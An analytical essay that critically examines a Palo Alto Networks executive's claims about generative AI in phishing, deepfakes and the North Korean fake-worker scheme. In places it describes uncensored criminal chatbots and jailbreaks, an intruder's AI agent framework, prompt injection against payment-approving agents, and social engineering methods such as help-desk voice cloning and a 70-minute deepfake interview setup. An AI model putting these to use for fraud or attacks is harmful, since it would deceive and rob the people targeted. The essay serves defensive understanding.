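# Wendi Whitmore on generative AI, deepfakes and social engineering by attackers

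## Wendi Whitmore's role and her first statements on generative AI in 2023

Wendi Whitmore is Chief Security Intelligence Officer at Palo Alto Networks, a US cybersecurity company. She previously ran the company's Unit 42, which studies attackers and helps organisations after a breach. Since 2023 she has argued in podcasts, interviews and testimony to Congress that attackers use generative AI to deceive people faster and more convincingly. Her view deserves attention because few people see as many breaches as she does, but her employer sells protection against the threat she describes. In 2023 and 2024 she made the argument without naming a case in which AI had demonstrably helped an attacker.

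She began her career as a special agent in the US Air Force's Office of Special Investigations, working on computer crime. She went on to Mandiant, then led the services team at CrowdStrike and the X-Force team at IBM, as she recounted in late 2024 on the FBI's podcast *Ahead of the Threat*. Much of that work was incident response, which means investigating and containing a security breach for the organisation that suffered it. Her official Palo Alto Networks biography, *Wendi Whitmore*, also lists her as an inaugural member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up to examine serious incidents. She worked on the board's investigation of Lapsus$, a criminal group that recruited people who understood how companies hire and manage contractors. She held her present title by May 2025, when she testified at the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Innovation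 Nation* hearing.

Unit 42 started in 2014 as a team of researchers who tracked attackers and published what they found. Whitmore joined in 2021 to combine it with Crypsis, a consultancy that Palo Alto Networks had bought. Crypsis was best known for investigating ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The merged group later began monitoring clients' networks as well. It handled about 1,400 investigations a year when she arrived and a little over 1,000 by late 2024, but the later cases were larger and the clients included more of the world's biggest companies.

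Casework of this kind is better evidence of how a breach happened than of whether the attacker used AI. Investigators can read a victim's logs, recover the attacker's software, and often work out how the intruder got in and how long the theft took. (The phishing and speed figures that Whitmore gave Congress in 2025 came from such cases.) But they mostly can't see the attacker's own computer, and a fluent fraudulent email looks the same in the victim's inbox whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The clients are also a selected group, since they all suffered a breach and could pay for help. For judging claims about AI, the lack of access to the attacker's computer probably matters more than the company's commercial interest.

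Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money, either instead of a technical break-in or alongside one. Bryan Vorndran, the FBI assistant director who co-hosted the podcast, described a version used by the ransomware group Black Basta. The attackers flood an employee's inbox with email, then call over Microsoft Teams, pose as the company help desk and offer to stop the flood. Phishing is social engineering through a message that appears to come from a trusted sender, such as a fake bank notice asking the reader to confirm an account.

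Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. For example, ChatGPT can write a polite reminder about an overdue invoice, which helps accountants but also scammers who send fake invoices. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio or video that makes someone appear to be another person, such as a phone call in a chief executive's imitated voice ordering an urgent payment.

### The September 2023 podcast

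Whitmore made her case on 21 September 2023 in an episode of *Threat Vector*, a segment that Unit 42 produced for the CyberWire's daily podcast. The interviewer was David Moulton, Unit 42's own director of thought leadership. In the transcript, The CyberWire's *From Nation States to Cybercriminals* (2023), he doesn't ask her for evidence.

She first described attacks in general, without mentioning AI, and said they were growing in scale, sophistication and speed at the same time. On scale, she said businesses depend on more outside software than before, so one flaw exposes many of them, sometimes within hours of its disclosure. On sophistication, she described intruders who understand how IT departments work and who move stolen data out through services that companies trust, such as Dropbox and Google Drive. On speed, she said attacks that once took days, weeks or months now took hours, while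 organisations needed six days on average to respond.

Moulton then asked where AI came in. Whitmore said that generative AI lets attackers operate faster, particularly in social engineering, the human part of their work, where it also "reduces language barriers" and makes their tactics more effective. She finished by mentioning two new chatbots marketed to criminals, WormGPT and FraudGPT, which she expected to help attackers "going forward".

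She didn't explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. Clumsy grammar used to give many phishing messages away, and a chatbot removes it. It also writes the hundredth version of a message as easily as the first. In a later article on criminal chatbots, her colleagues at Unit 42 warned that defenders could no longer rely on poor grammar to expose a fraud.

In her answer, Whitmore used the present tense for the effects on speed, language and persuasion, but the help from WormGPT and FraudGPT was a prediction. On a close reading, the line the producers chose to open the episode was also a prediction: she called AI "game-changing in terms of the impact it's going to have on attacks". The company's summary of the episode, Palo Alto Networks' *From Nation States to Cybercriminals* (2023), puts everything about AI in the present tense, and in the same sentence as a ransomware incident that Whitmore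 had raised for a different reason. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that AI had played a part in that incident.

Whitmore's argument about speed also has a gap. She said that whole attacks had shrunk from weeks to hours, and much of an attack is technical work inside the victim's network. A chatbot that drafts emails saves time before the attacker gets in. Both could be true, but faster writing doesn't explain faster theft, and she didn't connect the two. Speed still remained central to her thinking, up to her 2026 assessment that AI makes attacks faster but not new.

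### MOVEit and Muddled Libra

The two most detailed examples in the interview are real and serious, but neither is evidence about generative AI, and Whitmore didn't say that AI was involved in either.

MOVEit is a program that organisations use to transfer files. From May 2023 the ransomware group Clop exploited a flaw in it to attack more than 600 organisations, by Whitmore's count at the time. She used the case to illustrate scale, and it does that well. But Clop didn't need to fool anyone to exploit the flaw, so a tool for writing persuasive messages would have been little help.

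Muddled Libra, Unit 42's name for a criminal group that most others call Scattered Spider, is a more relevant example because it depends on social engineering, particularly against company help desks. Whitmore cited it for its understanding of how businesses and IT departments work. But its members speak English, as Vorndran pointed out on the FBI podcast, and Whitmore herself said there that many modern criminal groups now include native speakers. So AI had no language barrier to remove for one of the most prominent social engineering groups of 2023. If anything, the group's record shows how much skilled human callers could do without AI.

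She could still be right, since generative AI would probably help most the groups that lack fluent speakers, and those may be less famous. She came closest to making a link when she said that AI improves the tactics "used by these same threat actors", which connects the technology to a type of attacker but not to any particular attack.

Other researchers at the time supported her point about language. In *Hype vs. Reality*, a study of criminal forums for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho and Ciancaglini were sceptical about most claims of AI-driven crime, but concluded that criminals no longer needed to speak a victim's language to deceive them convincingly. In *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, Sophos looked at four forums and found that real uses of chatbots were mostly limited to social engineering and side tasks. One forum user recommended ChatGPT over Google Translate for targeting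 other countries, though such translation tools had been lowering the language barrier for some time before 2023.

### What became of WormGPT and FraudGPT

Whitmore's prediction about the two chatbots can be checked, and for the tools she named it turned out badly.

WormGPT's seller announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June, at €100 a month or €550 a year. He said he had built it on GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model, and he sold it as a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions. In July a tester for the security firm SlashNext asked it for an email pressuring an employee to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. A commenter on Krebs on Security (2023) thought the same email had all the usual warning signs. The seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid and that he was now blocking topics such as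 ransomware and financial crime.

That interview appeared on 8 August 2023. Sales of WormGPT stopped the same day, and the developer blamed media attention. In his closing announcement, which Sophos reproduced, he called WormGPT "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules. WormGPT had been off the market for about six weeks when Whitmore's episode aired.

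There was even less evidence of FraudGPT, which appeared on a Telegram channel in July 2023 at $90 a month, alongside several similar offers. The listings were gone by August. Sancho and Ciancaglini found promotional material and demonstration videos but no proof that it worked. They suspected that FraudGPT and the similar products simply passed requests to ordinary chatbots through stolen accounts.

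*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of these products. The Indiana University researchers paid for both WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access to either, and other buyers made the same complaint on the forums. WormGPT still took in more than $28,000 in two months. Sophos found no way to tell whether WormGPT had contributed to any real attack.

Lin and colleagues obtained working copies of nine other services, though, so these tools can't all be dismissed as fraud. One of the nine, WolfGPT, wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter, although Sancho and Ciancaglini had listed it as a possible fake. Several of the services ran on OpenAI's models, which fits the suspicion that sellers were mostly repackaging mainstream AI.

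Sellers revived the WormGPT name around 27 September 2025, when they began advertising "WormGPT 4" for $50 a month or $220 for life. When Unit 42 tested it, it produced a working script for encrypting files and a ransom note. More such products arrived in 2026. In *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, Ticong (2026) described MessiahGPT using findings from the security company Trellix. In *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, Markovic (2026) reported that Sophos had found Luciferus, a subscription service, on a hacking forum.

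Unit 42's researchers think criminals get a lot out of these tools, and wrote of the "democratization of cybercrime", but academic work gives that view limited support. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals mostly adopted mainstream AI products, and that beginners got little from them compared with ready-made scripts. AI did make a difference in running fake accounts in bulk and in "the production of approach emails and social frauds". *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, also only partly supports the idea that AI lowers barriers for criminals. In the two stages where fraudsters carry out the crime and extract the money, it counted just 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. Forum posts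 are an imperfect guide to what criminals do, since those with a profitable method have reason to keep quiet about it.

Of Whitmore's two statements about AI tools in September 2023, the one in the present tense has held up better. Criminals did use generative AI in deceptive messages, but they didn't need WormGPT or FraudGPT to do so.

### From "going to" to "now"

Whitmore used firmer language three months later, at a conference in December 2023, when she told the video programme theCUBE that criminals combined technical skill with social engineering attacks "which are now fueled by AI". SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals and nation states up their game in persistent global attacks* (2023) reports the interview and discloses that theCUBE was a paid media partner of the event, though the sponsors had no editorial control.

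She also went further than in September, saying that attackers were using AI "to effectively generate new types of malware". This is a stronger claim than the one about social engineering, and forum research from the same period offers little support for it. Sophos found only a few examples of criminals generating malware with AI, all at the proof-of-concept stage and none novel or sophisticated. Sancho and Ciancaglini saw malware developers using ChatGPT much as other programmers did, to produce snippets of code and tidy up their work. Unit 42 may have had cases that never appeared on a forum, but Whitmore described none in the published interview.

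Whitmore's fullest account from this period is the FBI interview of late 2024, and it is more careful about causes. Asked how criminals had become so good at exploiting the way businesses run, she first cited the mass of stolen passwords for sale. She then pointed to LinkedIn, where employees list the technologies their employers use, and to the native English speakers in criminal groups. She mentioned generative AI last, as something that "you couple" with those language skills, making communication much less of a barrier than before. In this account, AI is one of several causes, and the others would have improved social engineering without it.

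In that conversation, Vorndran said that phishing attempts had risen about 5,000% in a year and attributed the rise to generative AI. He gave no source for the figure and no way to separate the effect of AI from other causes. His co-host Jamil Farshchi, the chief technology officer of Equifax, objected to calling attackers "super advanced" merely because they speak good English.

Whitmore's overall view of AI was "quite positive". She told the hosts about a client whose automation had saved 223 working days of security work, a more concrete example than any she gave for the attackers' side. She also said that attackers were now getting past the communication barrier in speech and video as well as in writing, a claim she had not made in the 2023 podcast. Of deepfakes in particular, she said "we're certainly seeing that be leveraged by attackers". Sancho and Ciancaglini had judged the video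 deepfakes on sale to criminals in 2023 too poor to fool a victim fully, and had expected imitated voices to spread first. Whitmore didn't say which kind of deepfake Unit 42 was seeing, or how often.

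## The phishing and speed figures she gave Congress in 2025

Whitmore supported her argument with figures in written testimony to two House committees in 2025. Most of them come from Unit 42's casework and measure increases in phishing and the speed of data theft, but not how much AI contributed to either. The only figure from a direct test of AI is 25 minutes, the length of a simulated attack. In December she also told Congress that data theft in real attacks had become 100 times faster in four years, but Unit 42's case data don't support that claim.

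Whitmore's *Written Testimony* (2025) for the House Committee on Homeland Security on 28 May took its main figures from Unit 42's annual report on its cases. She left them out of her spoken statement that day. According to the committee's transcript, she said only that adversaries use AI to "enhance tactics like phishing", steal data faster and run more complex attacks. Nobody followed this up. Representative Eric Swalwell's prepared statement mentioned more sophisticated phishing, but he asked the witnesses about quantum computing, research funding and information sharing. When Whitmore brought up AI in her answers, she talked about the growing number of AI systems companies have to protect and about taking repetitive work off security staff.

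Whitmore's second *Written Testimony* (2025), for the Committee on Financial Services on 10 December, contains no phishing statistics. She warned of spear-phishing (phishing tailored to one target) that imitates trusted banks, and listed it alongside deepfake fraud and face-swapping. Most of the testimony is about using AI for defence and securing AI systems.

### Phishing's 23%

In May, Whitmore wrote that phishing was the most common way for attackers to first get into an organisation's systems in 2024, at 23%. Software vulnerabilities had led in 2023. She added that phishing campaigns, "fueled by generative AI", were now more sophisticated, convincing and scalable.

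The percentage comes from Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025*, which draws mainly on more than 500 cases from October 2023 to December 2024. About 80% of the victims were in the United States. If the percentage covers the whole sample, it represents roughly 115 cases. Of the phishing cases, 76% were business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a company email account, usually to redirect a payment. Ransomware was second at nearly 9%. Payment fraud depends on believable messages, so it's plausible that AI helped. Whitmore linked phishing's return to first place to AI, but the report doesn't mention AI as a cause where it describes that return.

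A rising share is weak evidence that phishing increased, because the share also depends on how many cases began in other ways. Suppose a firm handles 100 cases, 20 from phishing and 30 from software flaws. If flaws account for only 15 the next year and nothing else changes, phishing's share rises from 20% to 23.5%, though there are still only 20 phishing cases. Something like this may well have happened, since 2023 was the year of the MOVEit flaw.

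Unit 42's sample was also changing. The team was working with larger organisations that had better security, and it chose to emphasise cases that it thought revealed emerging trends. It had also offered to help customers investigate CVE-2024-3400, a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software, so that flaw was overrepresented in the data. Unit 42 corrected for this "in places" but didn't list which figures it adjusted. The correction seems reasonable, but if it was applied to the initial access figures, it would have lowered the share for vulnerabilities and raised the share for phishing.

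Phishing had also held first place before. Unit 42 wrote that it "reclaimed" the position, so phishing didn't need generative AI to get there.

To show that AI caused the rise, one would want to know how many of the successful phishing messages used it. *The Ransomware Speed Crisis* (De Angelo, 2025), a post on the company's blog, says that 82.6% of phishing emails used AI "in some form" by 2024. That is a share of all phishing emails, most of which never lead to a breach. For the figure, the post links to an outside page of cyberattack statistics, not to Unit 42's cases, and "in some form" could cover anything from a fully automated message to a grammar check.

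### Does AI-written phishing work better?

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, provides better evidence on whether AI makes phishing more convincing. The researchers tested emails on 101 participants in four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully AI-generated emails, and 56% for AI-generated emails that a person had checked and improved.

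The AI's emails drew far more clicks than generic phishing emails, but only about as many as emails written by skilled people. Each group had about 25 people, so one extra click moves the rate by around four percentage points, and the difference between 54% and 56% is meaningless. The AI system had also researched its targets, while the generic emails were not personalised, so much of its advantage over them probably came from tailoring rather than better prose.

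This supports Whitmore's word "scalable" more than her word "convincing". An expert has to research and write to each target by hand, while software that does equally well can repeat the job thousands of times. Models have improved a lot since 2024 and might beat the experts if the trial were repeated. But a trial like this measures what AI can do, not how many of Unit 42's roughly 115 phishing cases involved it.

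### The social engineering report

Unit 42 published a separate report on social engineering in July 2025, two months after the first testimony. Palo Alto Networks' summary, *Social Engineering on the Rise* (2025), lists the report's sources as over 700 incident response cases, data from the company's products and Unit 42's own threat research. Attackers got in through social engineering in 36% of the cases, CyberScoop reported. TechRepublic's *Social Engineering Attacks Surge in 2025, Becoming Top Cybersecurity Threat* (2025) gives the period as May 2024 to May 2025, but describes the figure as a share of all cyber intrusions, when it covers only Unit 42's clients.

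Phishing made up 65% of the social engineering cases, which were 36% of all cases. That puts phishing at 23.4% of all cases, almost exactly the figure Whitmore gave Congress. The two samples overlap by about eight months, so this isn't an independent check, but it suggests that phishing's share was flat going into 2025, while AI tools were getting better and cheaper.

Unit 42 called the rise of methods other than phishing one of the most revealing trends, and gave voice calls, fake browser alerts and manipulation of support staff as examples. In ClickFix, one such method, a web page shows a fake system error or a fake "prove you're human" test and persuades the visitor to run malicious software. Attackers can show everyone the same page, so they have little need for generative AI. Generative AI is better suited to voice calls. Callback or voice techniques featured in 23% of social engineering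 cases, and attackers impersonated the victim's own staff in 45%. The company said that voice techniques were becoming more sophisticated as attackers used AI, but it didn't say in how many cases they used it.

Palo Alto Networks described three levels of AI tooling that Unit 42 had seen in incidents:

- Automation tools speed up the steps of an intrusion.
- Generative AI writes personalised lures, clones voices and keeps up a conversation with the target.
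- Agentic AI, which carries out tasks of several steps with little or no human direction, researches targets across platforms and creates false identities.

The summary includes figures of 13% for ignored security alerts and 10% for missing multi-factor authentication, a second login check. It has no percentage for AI at any of the three levels, so the number of cases involving agentic AI is unclear. Counting automation as a level of AI also uses the term too broadly, since criminals were using scripts to try stolen passwords long before chatbots existed.

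### How fast real attackers steal data

Whitmore's May figures on speed are more reliable, because a victim's logs often record the timing. She wrote that attackers took data in under five hours in 25% of incidents in 2024, three times faster than in 2021, and in under an hour in 20% of incidents.

Unit 42 measures time to exfiltration, the time from an attacker's first access to the theft of data. The "three times faster" figure compares the fastest quarter of cases in 2021, which took under 15 hours, with the fastest quarter in 2024, which took under five. The median in 2024 was about two days, so a typical theft took much longer than the cases she highlighted.

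The report lists generative AI among the reasons for the acceleration, along with automation and ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers rent out ransomware to other criminals. But its three examples of fast attackers don't involve AI. In the first, the RansomHub group entered a local government's network through a remote-access service that lacked multi-factor authentication, and took 500 GB of data within seven hours. In the second, an intruder guessed the password to a university's remote-access account, and had stolen data and deployed ransomware within 18 hours. In the third, the Muddled Libra group talked its way past a service provider's help desk and controlled a powerful administrator account 40 minutes later.

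Better defence may account for some of the speed-up too. Unit 42 found that the time intruders spent in a network before anyone noticed fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 7 days in 2024. A company that catches an intruder on day seven prevents a theft that would have happened on day ten, so fewer slow thefts enter the statistics. Unit 42 also thought some clients were calling for help earlier, which would have the same effect. It's hard to say how large this effect is, but it would make theft look faster even if attackers had changed nothing.

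### The 25-minute experiment

In May, Whitmore wrote that AI-assisted attacks "could reduce" the time to exfiltration to 25 minutes, "a 100x increase in speed". She attributed this result to "a controlled experiment" and kept it separate from the casework.

Unit 42's researchers had simulated a ransomware attack, using generative AI at each stage. They described it as about 100 times faster than an attack without AI, for which they used the median time from their real cases, about two days. Two days is about 115 times as long as the simulated attack's 25 minutes.

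That baseline is a poor way to measure the effect of AI, because real intruders sleep, wait for colleagues, get lost in unfamiliar networks and sometimes go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. A simulation can skip most of those delays whether or not it uses AI. To isolate the effect of AI, the same team would have to attack the same network with and without it, and Unit 42 reported no such comparison. The difference is also much smaller when the simulation is compared with the fastest real attacks. One in five attackers in 2024 took less than an hour, and the simulated attack was at most 2.4 times faster than theirs.

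Palo Alto Networks' fullest account, *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025), appeared two weeks before the May hearing and adds little about the design. It doesn't give the number of runs, the AI models used, the defences on the target network or how much work people did by hand. Most of the post is about what future AI agents might do, with invented examples. In one, a finance chief ignores a phishing email, so the agent rewrites it in a more casual tone and sends it again through a fake Microsoft Teams chat.

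In that account, the 25 minutes ran from initial compromise to theft, so the result provides little evidence about AI's ability to deceive people, which is the core of Whitmore's argument. In December she said the same 25 minutes included reconnaissance and compromise, and she credited agentic AI, whereas Unit 42 had written of generative AI. Unit 42 had also acknowledged that the results were "lab-based", and judged attackers' actual use of generative AI to be "more evolutionary than revolutionary at this point".

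### Where "100x" came from

In her December testimony, Whitmore wrote that the time from compromise to data theft was "now 100x faster than four years ago". She cited no source for this figure, which she presented as the experience of real victims over the past year. She mentioned the 25-minute simulation separately, in the next paragraph.

The number goes back at least to November 2024, when Palo Alto Networks published *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats* (2024). The company expected the time to exfiltration to drop as low as 25 minutes "for some incidents" in 2025, which it called over 100 times faster in three years. By September 2025, De Angelo was writing that some attacks already finished in 25 minutes, but the source she linked to was the forecast. In her closing summary, she wrote that attack speed "has accelerated 100x", from nine days in 2021 to 25 minutes.

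That isn't even the right ratio for those two numbers. The possible comparisons come out very differently:

| Comparison | Earlier or slower | Later or faster | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest quarter of real cases, 2021 and 2024 | 15 hours | 5 hours | 3 times |
| Company's averages for real cases, 2021 and 2024 | 9 days | 2 days | 4.5 times |
| Median real case in 2024 and the simulation | 2 days | 25 minutes | 115 times |
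| Average real case in 2021 and the simulation | 9 days | 25 minutes | 518 times |

Only the comparison between the 2024 median and the simulation gives a factor close to 100, and it doesn't measure a change over four years. The two comparisons that use only real cases give factors of 3 and 4.5. If the average theft had become 100 times faster since 2021, the time it takes would have fallen from nine days to a little over two hours.

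Even the 4.5 figure is doubtful. Palo Alto Networks called both nine days and two days the "mean", while the incident response report gives two days as the median. A few intrusions that last for months can raise a mean far above the median, so part of the apparent drop could come from comparing a mean with a median. The company had also already given two days as its figure for 2023, so on these numbers the typical theft got no faster in 2024, even as generative AI spread.

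The December sentence contradicts what Whitmore told another committee in May, and the May version is the one to rely on. Most likely, someone restated the forecast or the laboratory ratio as a claim about real attacks.

### What the 2026 report adds

Real attacks got much faster in 2025, though not 100 times faster. Unit 42 (2026) handled more than 750 major incidents in more than 50 countries that year. The fastest intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes (Salivio, 2026). BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* gives the previous year's figure as 285 minutes, but doesn't mention that these figures cover only the fastest cases.

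Since 285 minutes is just under five hours, it is probably the same measure Whitmore used in May, the fastest quarter of cases. If so, those cases became about four times faster in one year, a bigger speedup than in the previous three years combined. The time fell from 15 hours in 2021 to 72 minutes in 2025, a factor of 12.5.

The timing of this jump fits an AI explanation better than the earlier figures did. Unit 42's *The Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) calls AI a "force multiplier" for attackers, but concedes that much of this activity is "beyond our ability to directly observe". Experienced investigators are still judging AI's share of the acceleration rather than measuring it.

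A 2026 case is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks than anything in Whitmore's two testimonies, because the victim was real and the attacker definitely used AI. CyberScoop reported that Unit 42 was investigating an intruder who used an AI agent framework to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than 10 hours. Sam Rubin, who runs Unit 42's consulting and threat intelligence work, estimated that this would have taken at least 10 days before AI, or about 24 times as long. This is one expert's estimate for one attack, and it concerns breaking into software rather than deceiving people.

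## Deepfaked executives and fake job applicants in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Whitmore extended her warnings from well-written emails to imitated voices and faces. The techniques she described are real, but it is hard to find a case in which investigators confirmed that a fraud succeeded because of a deepfaked executive. There is better evidence on North Korean workers who take remote jobs under false names. They use AI to get hired and sometimes to do the job, though they still depend on paid accomplices.

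### Five to ten seconds of audio

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that imitates them. *CEO Doppelgängers*, a Palo Alto Networks article about deepfaked executives, credits Whitmore with the claim that attackers can do this with 5 to 10 seconds of audio.

Her own version appears in Palo Alto Networks' *Why Culture Is the First Line of Defense*, adapted from her appearance on an IBM podcast in April 2025. She said it was "possible" to copy a voice from such a snippet "with frightening accuracy". Her example was a fraudulent call to a help desk, rather than a fake chief executive ordering a payment. She suspected that telling a colleague from a fake would "become a more common challenge", so she apparently didn't think it was very common yet.

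The sample length Whitmore gave is plausible. Microsoft researchers reported in January 2023 that their VALL-E model could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. But they tested it on recordings of people reading aloud. A help-desk call is harder because the caller has to answer unexpected questions without a pause, although a bad phone line hides many flaws. Whitmore gave no measurement to support "frightening accuracy", so her claim about quality has less evidence behind it than her claim about sample length.

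In May 2025, Whitmore told the House Committee on Homeland Security that attackers were already using AI for "deepfake-enabled social engineering", but she did not describe a case. In December, she warned another committee about deepfake fraud and about criminals using face-swapping to get past banks' "Know Your Customer" checks (Whitmore, 2025, *From Principles to Policy*). Banks use these checks to confirm who is opening an account, often by comparing a photo of an identity document with a live selfie. Face-swapping software can put the face from the document over the fraudster's own.

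She recommended that banks, security companies and regulators regularly share warning signs, detection methods and the results of simulated attacks. This was the only one of her five recommendations that mentioned deepfakes. Sharing this information makes sense because a fraudster rejected by one bank can try the same face and document at another. She gave no figure for how often face-swapping succeeds.

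### How an impersonation call works

*How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* (McWalters, 2026) describes a typical call to an IT help desk. The attacker clones an executive's voice from public recordings, such as keynotes and earnings calls, then rings as that executive, claiming to be locked out of an account and about to lose a deal. The employee takes the familiar voice as proof of identity. The urgency gives the employee a reason to skip the usual checks, and the caller's rank makes it awkward to insist on them. Many companies also judge help-desk staff on how quickly they finish calls. McWalters, who works at Google Cloud, wants companies to stop doing this for requests that involve identity.

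McWalters reports that voice phishing accounted for 23% of cloud-related security incidents in Google's latest annual study. He doesn't say how many of the callers used a cloned voice.

Confirming the request through a second channel can stop the fraud however good the imitation is. The employee hangs up and calls the executive at the number in the company directory. The attacker doesn't have the executive's phone, so the real executive answers and knows nothing about the request. This fails if the employee uses a number the caller supplied, or if the attacker also controls the second channel. It also fails if employees are afraid to call back, which is why Aaron Isaksen, who leads AI research at Palo Alto Networks, wants them to unlearn implicit trust.

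### The fake meeting

Mandiant, Whitmore's former employer and now part of Google, published one of the more detailed public accounts of an apparent executive deepfake. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes an investigation of an attack on a financial technology company by UNC1069, Mandiant's name for a financially motivated group that it links to North Korea with high confidence.

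The attackers had taken over a cryptocurrency executive's Telegram account, which they used to befriend the victim and send a link to book a 30-minute meeting. The meeting was on a fake Zoom page they ran, where the victim reported seeing a video, apparently a deepfake, of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive. The page then simulated an audio fault and displayed commands to fix it, a version of the ClickFix trick. The victim ran the commands, and Mandiant later found seven families of malicious software on the machine, including tools that stole passwords, browser data and Telegram data.

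Inman and Hernandez couldn't recover any evidence to confirm the use of AI, so the claim of a deepfake rests on what the victim reported. They knew of a similar incident with similar allegations, and of other evidence that the group uses AI to edit images and video. Any deepfake was only part of the deception. The hijacked account had won the victim's trust before the call, and the fake audio fault persuaded the victim to run the commands, so the attack might have worked with the camera off.

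The executive had apparently posted a warning about the hijacking from another social media profile, although Mandiant could not reach the executive to confirm this. The victim would probably have learned of the hijacking by checking with the executive anywhere except Telegram. Mandiant thinks the group stole the victim's data partly to deceive the next person.

### Two meanings of "doppelganger"

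In November 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) predicted a wave of "CEO doppelgängers" in 2026, meaning flawless real-time deepfakes. Whitmore used the term differently in a January 2026 interview with The Register. According to SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year*, she meant future AI agents that could approve transactions or contracts on an executive's behalf.

An attacker using a deepfake has to persuade someone who has authority. An AI agent of the kind Whitmore described would already have that authority, so the attacker would try to take control of the agent instead. One way is to plant instructions in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Calling the real chief executive exposes a deepfake, but it won't help if the agent approves a payment without anyone seeing the request. Companies would have to limit what the agent can approve.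 Whitmore calls the failure to do so the "superuser problem".

The two risks can combine, since a forged order from a deepfaked executive could set off a chain of automated actions. The company's article on doppelgängers moves between deepfakes and the AI avatars that executives commission for themselves, so a reader could easily miss the difference. An accounts clerk who calls back before paying can stop a deepfake from causing damage, although the company claims in the article that only tools for managing access can do so.

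### The North Korean IT worker scheme

Companies can't verify a job applicant's identity by calling a trusted number, as they can with their own chief executive. In one scheme, North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs, mainly to earn money for the state. The US Treasury estimated that such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

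Whitmore's colleague Evan Gordenker, a consulting director who investigates these workers, explained the scheme in Palo Alto Networks' *The Billion Dollar Hiring Scam Funding North Korea* (2026). Many of them log in from apartment blocks in northeastern China and eastern Russia, and one person may juggle three or four jobs. The United States and ten allies described much the same operation in IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published on 31 July. Together the two accounts give this picture:

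| Stage | Where AI helps | What accomplices do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False identity | Swaps faces into stock photos | Lend their names and identity documents |
| Application | Writes polished résumés in bulk | Help to open accounts on job platforms |
| Interview | Changes face, voice and accent live | Attend in the worker's place |
| Daily work | Writes code and emails | Receive the company laptop and set up remote access |
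| Payroll | No role described | Receive the wages and pass them on |
| Data theft | No role described | Provide the remote access the worker uses |

Gordenker called the accomplices "absolutely critical". Some run laptop farms, where they keep company laptops switched on so that workers abroad can control them and appear to be in the right country. Others go to an office, pass the identity checks and hand over control of the computer, so a company that doesn't hire remotely isn't necessarily safe. Gordenker had also seen ten contractors hired in a hurry, seven of them North Korean.

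Both accounts describe a growing use of accomplices, even at interviews, where deepfakes should be most useful. Companies in South Asia now specialise in attending interviews for other people. If deepfakes worked reliably, the North Koreans would have less reason to pay them. But unlike a hired stand-in, a deepfake lets the same worker fail an interview and return the next day with a new face.

About 80% of the wages go to the North Korean government, Gordenker said, and the rest pays the workers and their helpers. Workers also copy whatever data they can reach, which doesn't require AI because the employer has given them a login. Unit 42 has seen them take aircraft designs, but also documents of little value, such as a company's acceptable-use policy. Since late 2022, and much more often in 2025, workers who lose their jobs have threatened to publish the data unless the employer pays, sometimes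 only a final paycheck or $4,000.

Whitmore told the House Committee on Homeland Security in May 2025 that insider cases tied to North Korea had tripled in 2024. She linked them to stolen information and extortion, but didn't mention AI or fake applicants in that passage. She didn't give a starting number for the increase.

Part of the increase could come from better detection, which would bring Unit 42 more cases even if the number of North Korean workers stayed the same. Gordenker recalled that employers used to react with disbelief when they learned whom they had hired, whereas personnel departments that know about the scheme now spot suspicious candidates themselves. The scheme probably also grew, since Gordenker describes it spreading towards Europe from late 2023, but the tripling isn't a measure of AI's effect.

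### A fake candidate in 70 minutes

In April 2025 Unit 42 published a test of how hard it is to make a deepfake for a job interview. One researcher, with no experience of image manipulation and little knowledge of deepfakes, made a working one in 70 minutes. The researcher used a five-year-old computer with a consumer graphics card bought in late 2020, free deepfake software and an AI search engine for instructions. The faces came from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist, and a single picture was enough for each identity. The researcher spent most of the time getting the altered video into the conferencing software as if it came from a webcam.

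The result had visible flaws. Quick head movements distorted the face, and sudden changes in lighting showed up around its edges. The lips lagged slightly behind the speech. A hand passing in front of the face disrupted the image most, so Unit 42 suggested that interviewers ask candidates to do that. A more powerful graphics card gave a more convincing picture.

This is good evidence that cost and skill no longer stop many people from making a deepfake. It is weaker evidence that the fake would get anyone hired, because Unit 42 judged its own video and reported no trial with recruiters who weren't expecting a deepfake. A researcher at a security company may also learn such tools faster than most beginners. But the flaws don't reassure me much, because a North Korean team can practise for weeks and needs only a few successes among hundreds of applications.

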